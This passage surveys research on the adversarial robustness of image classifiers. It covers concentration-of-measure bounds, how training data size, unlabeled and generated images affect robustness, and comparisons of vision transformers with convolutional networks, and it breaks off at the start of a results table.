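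Actual networks were far less robust than these limits allowed. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.02% of the image's norm was enough to fool an ordinarily trained WideResNet on a quarter of images, compared with 0.20% for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training made the network ten times as robust, but the theoretical limit was still 50 times higher. Fawzi and colleagues thought their limit for images was probably too high.

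They also proved that accurate classifiers share adversarial examples on data of this kind. If two classifiers disagree on a small fraction δ of images, the guaranteed fraction of images on which the same change can fool both is only 2δ lower than the guaranteed fraction for a single classifier. This fits the early transfer experiments, but the changes in the theorem are much larger than those that fooled the networks in practice.

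The bound applies to any way of sorting images into classes, including human vision. If people really resist small changes, then a smooth generator with very many random inputs cannot describe natural images. Fawzi and colleagues drew this conclusion, and it is a good reason not to treat a theorem of this kind as a fact about photographs.

### A threshold that depends on the noise in the data

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a theorem that includes several earlier results as special cases. It assumes that the images of each class follow a distribution that satisfies Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality, which roughly means that moving the distribution a long way always makes it statistically very different. Normal distributions satisfy the inequality, as do many others with a single peak. The theorem also assumes that the classifier makes some errors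 on clean images of the class.

Robust accuracy must then fall quickly once the l-infinity budget passes

σ × √(2 ln(1/error) / p)

where p is the number of pixel values, "error" is the clean error rate on the class, and σ is a measure of how much images of the class vary. At twice this budget, robust accuracy can be no higher than the clean error rate.

σ, and therefore the threshold, depends heavily on how much the pixels vary together. Suppose a class follows a normal distribution over 3,072 pixel values, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a classifier has a 5% error rate. If the pixels vary independently, σ is 0.25 and the threshold is about 0.011, or 3/255. If they all rise and fall together, σ is about 14 and the threshold is 0.61, far above any usual budget. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together, so real images are somewhere between these extremes.

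Dohmatob also tested an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 98% clean accuracy. As the perturbation budget grew, its accuracy fell slowly at first and then collapsed, as the theorem predicts. This is weak evidence that MNIST meets the theorem's conditions, because accuracy can collapse for other reasons, such as a lack of adversarial training.

### Image size and complexity

MNIST images have 784 pixel values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, so the difference in robustness might come from the number of dimensions alone. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by replacing each MNIST pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height this way adds no information but gives each image 3,136 values, slightly more than a CIFAR-10 image has.

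They proved that enlarging the images leaves the problem as hard as before. Under the l2 norm, doubling an image's width exactly doubles both the norm of the image and the distance at which every classifier becomes vulnerable. In the experiment, adversarially trained networks likewise tolerated about twice the distortion each time the width doubled. Ordinarily trained networks did worse on the larger images, which must be a failure of training, since the theorem rules out a difference in the limits.

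*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pan and Zufelt, 2020) reports that, without adversarial training or another defence, networks trained on smaller versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images nearly always resisted attacks better. Results on enlarged digits suggest that this difference comes more from the networks than from the data.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared the enlarged MNIST with CIFAR-10. Both have ten classes and about the same number of pixel values, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The number of dimensions cannot explain this gap, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to the complexity of the images. Digits are simple shapes with highly correlated pixels, so they occupy a tiny part of the cube and their density U is very large. Photographs vary in many more ways and are more spread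 out, which lowers U and strengthens the theorem's guarantee of adversarial examples.

This explanation is plausible and fits the comparison between Fashion-MNIST and its outlines. But nobody can calculate U for real photographs, and the experiment compared particular networks, so it does not prove that the limits for the two datasets differ.

### Whether real images meet the assumptions

Shafahi and colleagues admitted that the exact distribution of real images is unknown, and called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". In *It Is All About Data* (2023), Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues surveyed 77 papers on how data affects robustness and found that most of the theory assumes simple artificial distributions that differ from real datasets in important ways.

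*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that the concentration arguments depend on the fact that most points in a high-dimensional shape are close to its surface. The arguments do not apply to natural images if these are all near the centre of their class's region, far from any boundary.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption on data. Any imperfect classifier gets some set of inputs wrong, and an attacker succeeds on every image within the budget of that set. They looked for a set that contains a fixed share of the data but has as few other images as possible nearby. If such a set exists, concentration does not prevent a classifier with that error rate from being robust. For l-infinity budgets, they searched among sets made by removing boxes from the space, and proved that their estimate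 of concentration approaches the true value as the number of boxes and the amount of data grow.

In most settings, the best networks of the time were much less robust than this limit. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 18.1% of images were either in the error set the method found or close enough for an attacker to move them into it. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reports a better set, for which this share is only 6.3%. An ideal classifier with the same clean error rate could therefore have a robust accuracy of at least 93.7%, close to its clean accuracy. The paper concludes that concentration is not an important cause of existing networks' weakness on these datasets.

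This is the strongest evidence that the theorems do not explain why CIFAR-10 networks are easy to fool, but it has two limits. First, as Mahloujifar and colleagues stressed, a suitable classifier might exist and still be impossible to learn in practice. Second, under their definition, an altered image counts as an error only if the classifier gets its true label wrong, while the usual tests use the original image's label. The two approaches agree only when small changes never alter what an image shows.

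Researchers have also tried to calculate how much error an attacker can always cause on a real dataset. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, Bhagoji and colleagues derived lower bounds on this error from the cost of moving one distribution of images onto another, but measured that cost on sampled images without showing how the result relates to the full distribution the samples came from.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives a less optimistic estimate by making the imagined classifier more realistic. The earlier method allows errors on any images, but real networks tend to misclassify images whose labels are uncertain. When the errors were required to have about as much label uncertainty as those of good networks, the estimated limit for CIFAR-10 fell in every setting tested. Concentration alone had implied a limit of up to 90%.

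## Changing the training data for the same task

Ding and colleagues saturated or blurred the test images as well as the training images. Someone who has to classify ordinary photographs can change only the training images. With adversarial training, extra images have raised robust accuracy on unchanged test sets by about 7 to 11 points. With ordinary training, robust accuracy stayed at zero even with ten times as many images. A training set built with the help of an adversarially trained network did modestly better.

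### How many examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked whether a training set large enough for clean accuracy is also large enough for robust accuracy. They started with an artificial problem with two equally likely classes, +1 and −1. Each input is a fixed vector θ of d numbers for class +1, or −θ for class −1, plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in every number. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical entry has a size of about 1. The noise can be much larger, with σ up to a small constant times d^(1/4).

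One labelled example is enough to learn a good classifier. Its weights are w = yx, the example x multiplied by its label y, and it classifies a new input by the sign of the input's dot product with w. Each weight is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over all d weights, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that the error is very likely at most 1%.

Under attack, the noise in the weights adds up instead of cancelling. An attacker who may change every number by ε can shift the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise increases this sum without helping the classifier. Averaging yx over n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%, up to a constant factor.

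Suppose d is 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 3.7. A classifier learned from one example misclassifies about one new input in 10,000, but an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can fool it on about 80% of new inputs. If the classifier instead averages ten examples, the same attack almost never succeeds.

A better learning method cannot remove the need for more data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, again up to a constant, the expected robust error of any classifier is practically 50%, no better than guessing. A small training set leaves a lot of uncertainty about θ, so the best estimate of θ has entries small enough for the attacker to subtract it from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. The training examples then provide no way to tell the two classes apart.

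This one change works against every classifier, so in this problem all architectures are equally weak when the training set is too small, and they share adversarial examples. A larger training set removes the weakness. The number of examples needed grows with √d, where d is the number of values in each input, so inputs four times as large need about twice as many examples.

The result depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, every number is +1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. As before, one training example is enough for good clean accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more for robust accuracy. But a classifier that first replaces each number with its sign undoes any change smaller than 1, so it can be robust after a single example. Rounding the pixels of black-and-white images protects a classifier for the same reason.

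### Smaller versions of three datasets

To test whether the same holds for real images, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (images of house numbers). Each larger subset contained the smaller ones. For each subset they kept the best result over several training budgets and network sizes, so that poor settings would not be mistaken for a lack of data.

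On all three datasets, models needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack than on clean images. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. There, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues found the same large gap between accuracy on attacked training images and accuracy on attacked test images that Mądry's wide network had shown. They suggested that the dataset's 50,000 training images may be too few to train a standard convolutional network robustly.

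They also replaced the first layer of the MNIST network with a fixed one that thresholds the pixels. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, where most pixels are neither black nor white, the same layer made no significant difference. An architecture that reduces the number of images needed on one dataset may therefore not do so on another.

### Extra photographs without labels

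Robust training may not need many more labelled photographs, which are expensive. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai et al., 2019) divides the expected robust error into two parts. One part measures whether the classifier is right on clean inputs, which requires labels. The other measures whether its answer stays the same when an attacker changes the input, and can be estimated without labels.

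Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this works in the two-class problem above. The few labelled examples that give good clean accuracy are enough for robust accuracy too, if the learner also has enough unlabelled ones. They then tried it on CIFAR-10 with a method they called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
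2. Use this network to label the extra images.
3. Train a second network on all the images, with a loss that also penalises any change in its predictions under attack.

The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection of which CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset. Most of the collection shows things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise those ten classes and an eleventh for everything else. They took the 50,000 best matches for each of the ten, leaving out any image close to one in the test set.

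With these 500,000 images, Carmon and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 that reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier network trained with the same kind of loss. They attributed the 7-point gain to the unlabelled data. Their network scores 59.53% under AutoAttack on RobustBench, so the 62.5% was about 3 points too high, and a stronger attack could lower the 55.4% as well. But weak attacks are unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the extra images also raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8% in networks whose robustness they could prove.

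They also trained a network on the same 500,000 images without any robust training. It had a clean accuracy of 96.4% and a robust accuracy of 0%. This is the most direct evidence here on whether a larger training set makes an ordinary network robust, and at this scale it did not.

The SVHN experiment isolates the effect of data best, because its robust networks differ only in their training sets. SVHN has a core set of 73,000 images and an extra set of 531,000 easier ones, all labeled. Carmon and colleagues trained one network on the core set, one on both sets, and one on both sets with the labels removed from the extra images. The attack budget was 4/255.

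| Training set | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| All 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The extra images added 10.7 points of robust accuracy without their labels and 11.1 points with them, so the images alone gave about 96% of the benefit. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar share, over 95%, from separate experiments. It also reports a 4-point improvement on the best CIFAR-10 result at the time, using uncurated images from 80 Million Tiny Images.

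Further tests by Carmon and colleagues show which properties of the extra data matter:

- **Number of images.** The first 100,000 gave roughly half the gain of all 500,000, although difficulties in tuning the training made the trend hard to measure.
- **Relevance.** Robust accuracy still improved noticeably when half of the extra images were random pictures from the collection.
- **Number of labels.** With 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the 500,000 unlabelled ones, the network was more robust than one trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone.
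- **New images or altered old ones.** Two popular methods of data augmentation improved clean accuracy but added essentially nothing to robust accuracy.

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes cases in which enlarging the training set lowers a robust model's accuracy on clean inputs, or lowers it for a while before raising it again. It also cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models. But in the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, clean and robust accuracy rose together.

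### Generated images

Half a million suitable photographs are not always available. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, instead trained generative models on the original CIFAR-10 training images and added the models' output to the training set. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 66.10%, 8.96 points above the previous record without outside data. Both networks were WideResNet-70-16s, so the architecture does not explain the gain. The same architecture had reached 65.87% with extra real photographs, so the generated images were about as useful. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by a smaller 3.29 points, to 33.49%.

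Training on generated images can help even though the generator was trained only on the original training images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for this: the ordinary classifier that labels the generated images is accurate enough, the generator rarely produces adversarial examples for that classifier (since their labels would be wrong), and it produces realistic images often enough.

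An ordinary classifier can meet the first two conditions even though any attacker can fool it, because adversarial examples rarely arise by chance. The robust network can then learn to keep its answers stable around many more points than the original images provide. Gowal and colleagues found that even adding random data drawn from a normal distribution improved robustness, so the added images do not have to look real.

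Better image generators have helped more than larger numbers of generated images. When researchers went from 1 million to 100 million generated images in 2021, robust accuracy rose by only about 2 to 3 points for each of three network sizes. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model, a generator that starts with random noise and removes it in steps to produce an image. Its images were closer to real ones by the FID score. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million of them reached 70.69% robust accuracy, 4.58 points above the previous best, with half as many generated images as Gowal's network.

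The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy rose by 8.03 points to 42.67%. Under the l2 norm, at a budget of 128/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 4.44 points to 84.86%. None of these networks used outside images. Image quality may not explain the whole difference from Gowal's network, because the two teams worked two years apart and may have trained differently. But the result agrees with the scaling laws that Bartoldson's group later fitted, in which poor images limit how much a larger dataset can help.

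Diffusion models can also help without changing the training set. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes training a classifier so that its internal values also match those of a diffusion model, which consistently improved adversarial training on several datasets. This method changes the training procedure, so not every benefit of a better diffusion model comes from the data.

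### A "robustified" CIFAR-10

All of these gains required adversarial training or something like it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tried to move robustness into the dataset, so that ordinary training would produce a robust network.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x), the product of the label and the feature, is positive on average. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the small change to each image that lowers the product most. A faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats could be useful but not robustly useful, since a small change can erase it or add it to a picture of a dog. Ordinary training rewards a network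 for using any useful feature, including those that are not robustly useful.

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to do it indirectly:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and record the values in its second-to-last layer for a training image x.
2. Pick another training image at random.
3. Change this second image by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until it produces nearly the same values in that layer as x does.
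4. Save the result with the label of x, and repeat for every training image.

The new image has the features that the robust network uses to recognise x. Its other features come mostly from the random starting image, so they should be unrelated to the label, and training on the new dataset should not teach a network to use them. In a variant, the process started from random noise.

They then trained networks in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images. For comparison, they built a control dataset by the same steps, but used an ordinarily trained network instead of the robust one. The perturbation budgets are measured in the l2 norm.

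| Training images | Training | Clean | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified, from images | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robustified, from noise | Ordinary | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Control, from images | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The robustified data raised robust accuracy at the larger budget from zero to between 22% and 29%, with the same kind of training and the same test images. The control shows that this kind of processing does not make models more robust regardless of the dataset. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when they trained architectures other than the one used to produce the data, so the images did not simply encode one network's weights.

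The training set does increase robustness, but making it requires first training a robust network. The robustness comes from adversarial training, and most of it is lost in the transfer, since the adversarially trained network kept 70.90% accuracy under attack.

### Learning from adversarial changes alone

Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset whose labels look wrong to a person, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". For each training image, they picked another class, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the image to that class, and used that class as the label.

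Networks trained on this data nevertheless classified 63.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly when the wrong labels were chosen at random. When each class was always given the same wrong label, which made the visible object misleading, they still classified 43.7% correctly. The adversarial changes must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of the class given as the label.

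If different networks learn these patterns from the same data, an attack on one should often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the dataset with fixed wrong labels, made by attacking a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50. This supports the view that networks share adversarial examples partly because they share training data. Shared data does not explain all adversarial examples, since Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer and from which a network cannot learn to classify.

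### Robustified data under AutoAttack

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) make the strongest criticism of the robustified dataset in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They rebuilt the dataset, trained a ResNet-18 on it, and tested the model with AutoAttack instead of the original PGD attack. They concluded that the so-called robust features are not robust.

Their own results support a milder conclusion for ordinary supervised training. At an l2 budget of 0.5, the network kept an accuracy of 18.93%, not much below the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues had measured on a larger network. At an l-infinity budget of 4/255, it kept 12.37%. Part of this drop is due to the larger budget, since a change of 4/255 per pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image can have an l2 norm of up to 0.87. An ordinary network scores about zero in both tests, so the training set still adds 12 to 19 points. But 12.37%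 at half the usual l-infinity budget is far below what adversarial training achieves.

The same training set can also appear to give almost no robustness or a moderate amount, depending on whether training uses data augmentation. Tsilivis and colleagues had reported that the dataset gives no robustness under the l-infinity version of AutoAttack, but they trained without augmentation. Li and colleagues found that random flips and crops raised accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49% under the l2 attack and from 4.27% to 12.37% under the l-infinity attack, while clean accuracy rose by only 4 points.

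The criticism is more convincing for other ways of learning. Li and colleagues also trained three kinds of network without labels. One learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, one to fill in hidden patches, and one to remove noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's output. Robustified data gave these networks almost no protection. At 4/255, the worst of the four learning methods had a robust accuracy of 0.23% on data made with one robust network and 1.16% on data made with another.

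Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. So the patterns that make a network easy to fool depend both on how it learns and on its data. Li and colleagues suggested that a robust system will need changes to both.

### Models trained on up to 22 billion images

The datasets so far are tiny by current standards. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 existing image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested all of them on ImageNet photographs that they had altered in six ways:

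- random changes of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- a semi-transparent pattern of circles over the picture
- a semi-transparent pattern of polygons
- a new background behind the main object
- noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage
- drawings, embroidery and other artistic versions of the same kinds of object

For each alteration, they measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong afterwards. Averaged over the six groups, it followed this line, where x is the number of training images:

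attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(x)

The line falls from 36.3% at 1.2 million images to 22.8% at 22 billion, a drop of about 13.5 points for a training set about 18,000 times as large.

However, the larger training sets were mostly used for larger models, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two sizes. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while a model ten times as large lowered it by 12.53. Over the whole range of training sets, accounting for model size reduces the estimated drop due to data from 13.5 points to about 2.

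This second estimate may be too low because the 36 models also differ in architecture, learning method and data quality, and a formula with two variables cannot separate all of these effects. Comparisons within a model family suggest a larger effect. Zimmerli and colleagues examined four versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions. All four are large vision transformers with the same number of parameters. The table gives the average success rate and the rates for two of the alterations.

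| Training set | Images | Average | Hue | Densest circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller version | 400 million | 27.1% | 16.1% | 83.0% |
| MetaCLIP, full version | 2.5 billion | 24.3% | 14.5% | 77.3% |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 24.0% | 10.8% | 87.7% |
| Parts of LAION-2B and COYO-700M | 2 billion | 18.5% | 11.5% | 69.8% |

The two MetaCLIP sets were collected the same way, and training on the larger one lowered the average by 2.8 points. That is about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in data, close to the figure from the first formula. In the BEiTv2 family, further training on a larger version of ImageNet lowered the average from 25.4% to 20.1% with the architecture unchanged. These are only two pairs, but they suggest that the effect of model size in the second formula includes some of the effect of data.

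The last three rows have similar numbers of images, but their averages differ by up to 5.8 points. The model in the last row uses a modified transformer called EVA-02, so its lead may not come from data alone. DFN-2B was strictly filtered for quality. The model trained on it resisted hue changes better than either MetaCLIP model but did worst against the densest circles. Zimmerli and colleagues suggested that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

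In some cases, curation seems to matter more than the amount of data. The largest version of DINOv2, which learned without labels from 142 million selected images, had the lowest average attack success rate, 10.3%. Two of the SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many images from the web, came close but did no better. Across all the models, those trained on images collected automatically from the web had attack success rates about 6 to 7 percentage points higher than others trained on the same amount of data, according to the lines that Zimmerli and colleagues fitted to each group.

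A small amount of suitable data can also be as effective as a very large amount of general data. Zimmerli and colleagues gave an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 three more rounds of training, with polygon patterns laid over half of the images. On a ten-class test with a denser and more opaque pattern, its accuracy rose from 26% to 87%, about the same as that of a mid-sized DINOv2. It was less accurate on patterns in colours it had not seen.

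### Web-scale training and white-box attacks

None of these alterations is a small change chosen to fool a particular model, as an adversarial example is. Many are large and obvious, and every model was tested on the same ones. Zimmerli and colleagues left gradient-based attacks to future work. Their results are good evidence that some training sets help a model handle unusual pictures, but an attacker who knows the weights looks for the worst change rather than a typical one.

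The white-box results on smaller datasets give little reason to expect the same advantage there. The network that Carmon and colleagues trained normally on 550,000 images was more accurate than their robust one but had no robustness. In the AutoAttack tests that Liu's group ran on ImageNet models, pre-training on 14 million images made the plain vision transformer more robust but the Swin transformer less robust. The nearly blank images described earlier easily fool CLIP itself.

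## Vision transformers against convolutional networks

A convolutional network's filters are often only three pixels wide, so each unit in its first layers responds only to a small area of the image, and deeper layers combine information from further apart. A vision transformer (ViT) instead turns each patch of the image, usually 16 pixels wide, into a list of numbers with a single learned linear operation. Its self-attention layers then update each patch's list with a weighted mix of the others, so opposite corners of the image can influence each other from the first of these layers.

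Vision transformers and convolutional networks are so different that, if architecture has a large effect on robustness, comparing them should show it. Several groups reported in 2021 that transformers were more robust. When others matched the networks' size and training more closely, most of this advantage disappeared for attacks under the norm used in training, but part of it remained for attacks under other norms.

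### The first comparisons

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports AutoAttack results for publicly available ImageNet networks. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.001 (about a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record), the small transformer ViT-S/16 was 48.1% accurate and a version of ResNet-50 was 13.2% accurate. At 0.003, their accuracy fell to 6.0% and 0.2%. At 0.01, which is below the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, no network scored more than 0.1%.

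Shao and colleagues traced the transformer's advantage to fine detail. They took the changes a PGD attack made to an image and kept either the part that varies slowly across the image or the part that varies quickly from pixel to pixel. With only the slowly varying part, raising the attack budget from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered the accuracy of ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 by 16 points each. With only the quickly varying part, ViT-B/16 fell 33 points to 33.4%, and ResNet-50 fell 44 points to 3.3%. The transformer evidently relied less on faint edges and textures.

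Two of their results do not fit a simple ranking of the two families. Swin-S, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, scored only 7.9% at the smallest budget, below ResNet-50. ViT-B/16's score differed by 20 points depending on how it was trained. The standard version scored 39.8%, and a version trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, scored 59.8%.

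*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) tested networks trained on up to 300 million images against attacks with a budget of 1/255. Among networks trained on 1.3 million images, transformers resisted an eight-step PGD attack better than ResNets of equivalent size. After pre-training on 12.8 million images, transformers still did better against PGD, but ResNets did better against a one-step attack. The paper suggests that the linear operation at the start of a ViT helps a one-step attack find a pattern coordinated across a large region, and that this help no longer matters when the attack takes more steps.

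At this small budget, adversarial examples also rarely transferred between the two families. Changes built against a ViT lowered a ResNet's accuracy by at most 2.5 points, and changes built against a ResNet lowered a ViT's by at most 0.6 points.

### ResNet-50 and DeiT-S

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that these comparisons were unfair because they often set ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, against ViT-B, with about 86 million, and the networks had trained on different data for different lengths of time. Shao and colleagues had deliberately used networks tuned separately by their designers, arguing that any single training setup might favour one kind. Both positions are reasonable, but comparing separately tuned networks cannot show whether an advantage comes from the architecture.

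Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with about 22 million weights, for 100 passes through ImageNet. Their clean accuracies were almost identical, at 76.9% and 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S scored 22.1% and ResNet-50 scored 17.8%. With a budget of 4/255, both scored 0%. Shao and colleagues had earlier tested a version of DeiT-S that also learned from another network's outputs, and it scored 43.1% at the smaller budget, so training probably accounts for much of the advantage they found.

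The match was imperfect because DeiT-S still had a different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) and much stronger data augmentation. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) trained 49 ImageNet architectures with the same augmentation and other settings. The five most robust under AutoAttack were all transformers of the ViT, DeiT and ViTAE types. This is evidence that transformers have a real advantage under ordinary training, but a ranking does not show how large it is, and both networks tested by Bai and colleagues scored zero at the usual budget.

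Training both families with the same recipe can also favour one of them, as Shao and colleagues feared. Tang and colleagues used aligned settings and found convolutional networks better than transformers on images with noise, blur or weather effects. Bai and colleagues gave each network its own augmentation and found DeiT-S 9.9 points better than ResNet-50 on a standard set of such images.

### Adversarial training and one changed function

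Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially at 4/255, using a one-step attack to save computation. DeiT-S at first reached only about 4% accuracy under a short PGD attack, because its strong augmentation and the adversarial changes together made the training images too hard. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data raised its accuracy to about 44%.

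The resulting transformer was 9 points more robust than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack. The networks also differed in their activation function, which each unit applies to its input. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, the usual choice, which replaces negative values with zero, while DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Bai and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with GELU.

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
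|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU activation function closed the whole gap with DeiT-S. But the training settings were chosen separately for each network, because neither could use the other's full recipe. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. DeiT-S could train with ResNet-50's optimiser and light augmentation, but its accuracy under the 100-step attack fell to 31.9%, about the same as ResNet-50 with ReLU, and its clean accuracy fell to 59.9%.

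### Why a smooth activation function helps

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, had already shown that the benefit comes from avoiding ReLU's abrupt change in slope. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as its input passes zero, so a tiny change to the input can switch a unit's contribution to the gradient on or off. Adversarial training uses gradients both to attack the images and to update the weights, and this jump can harm both steps.

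A smooth replacement for ReLU is the parametric softplus,

f(x) = (1/α) ln(1 + exp(αx))

whose slope is 1/(1 + exp(−αx)). With α = 10, the slope is 0.475 at x = −0.01 and 0.525 at x = 0.01, where ReLU's would be 0 and 1. Further from zero the two functions are almost the same.

Xie and colleagues first kept ReLU in ResNet-50 and used the slope of softplus only to compute gradients during training, so the architecture didn't change. They measured robust accuracy on ImageNet using a 200-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

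| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Finding adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Also using softplus in the network itself raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. With another smooth function, SILU, the network reached 42.3% robust accuracy and 69.7% clean accuracy. Keeping ReLU and adding computation helped less. A second attack step during training added only 0.6 points of robust accuracy, and training for twice as long lowered it by 1.8 points.

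Gradient masking probably doesn't explain these gains, because a smooth function gives an attacker better gradients to follow. The gain from GELU also held under AutoAttack.

An activation function is part of a network's architecture. Two ResNet-50s that differed only in this function ended up 9 points apart after the same adversarial training. This is evidence against the claim that architectures become equally robust when trained with the same robust method. But of the 5.7 points that softplus added, 3.9 came from better training gradients alone, which don't require changing the network. The remaining 1.8 may come from the function itself or from removing the mismatch between the network and the gradients used to train it.

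### Patch attacks

Data augmentation accounted for the difference in robustness under another threat model, the patch attack. In a patch attack, the attacker may completely replace the contents of small areas of the picture but can't change the rest. Bai and colleagues allowed four textured patches covering up to 10% of the image. The ordinarily trained DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept 19.7%.

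A patch could plausibly do less damage to a network that weighs evidence from the whole image, but DeiT-S had also practiced on partly covered pictures. It trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. Training ResNet-50 with CutMix alone raised its accuracy under attack to 49.1%. It scored 48.6% with the same three kinds of augmentation as DeiT-S, and 52.4% with its best combination. ResNet-50 kept its lead when the attacker could use ten patches, at 34.5% against about 29% for DeiT-S.

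This 28-point gap therefore came from how the networks were trained on the same photographs. Carmon and colleagues tested popular augmentation methods on CIFAR-10 and found that they added almost no robustness to small changes to every pixel, so the value of these methods depends on whether they resemble the attack.

### Norms not used in training

The results so far for adversarially trained networks used the same norm in training and testing. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity changes of 8/255, then attacked them under other norms as well. They used the same optimiser, augmentation and number of epochs for every network.

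One of the other norms was l1, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. Its budget of 40 is enough to turn 40 of an image's 3,072 values from fully dark to fully bright. The l2 budget was 1.5, three times the usual one. In the table, ResNet, ResNeXt and VGG are convolutional, and the other four are transformers, some of which include convolutions.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean | l-infinity, AutoAttack | l2, PGD | l1, PGD |
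|---|---|---|---|---|---|
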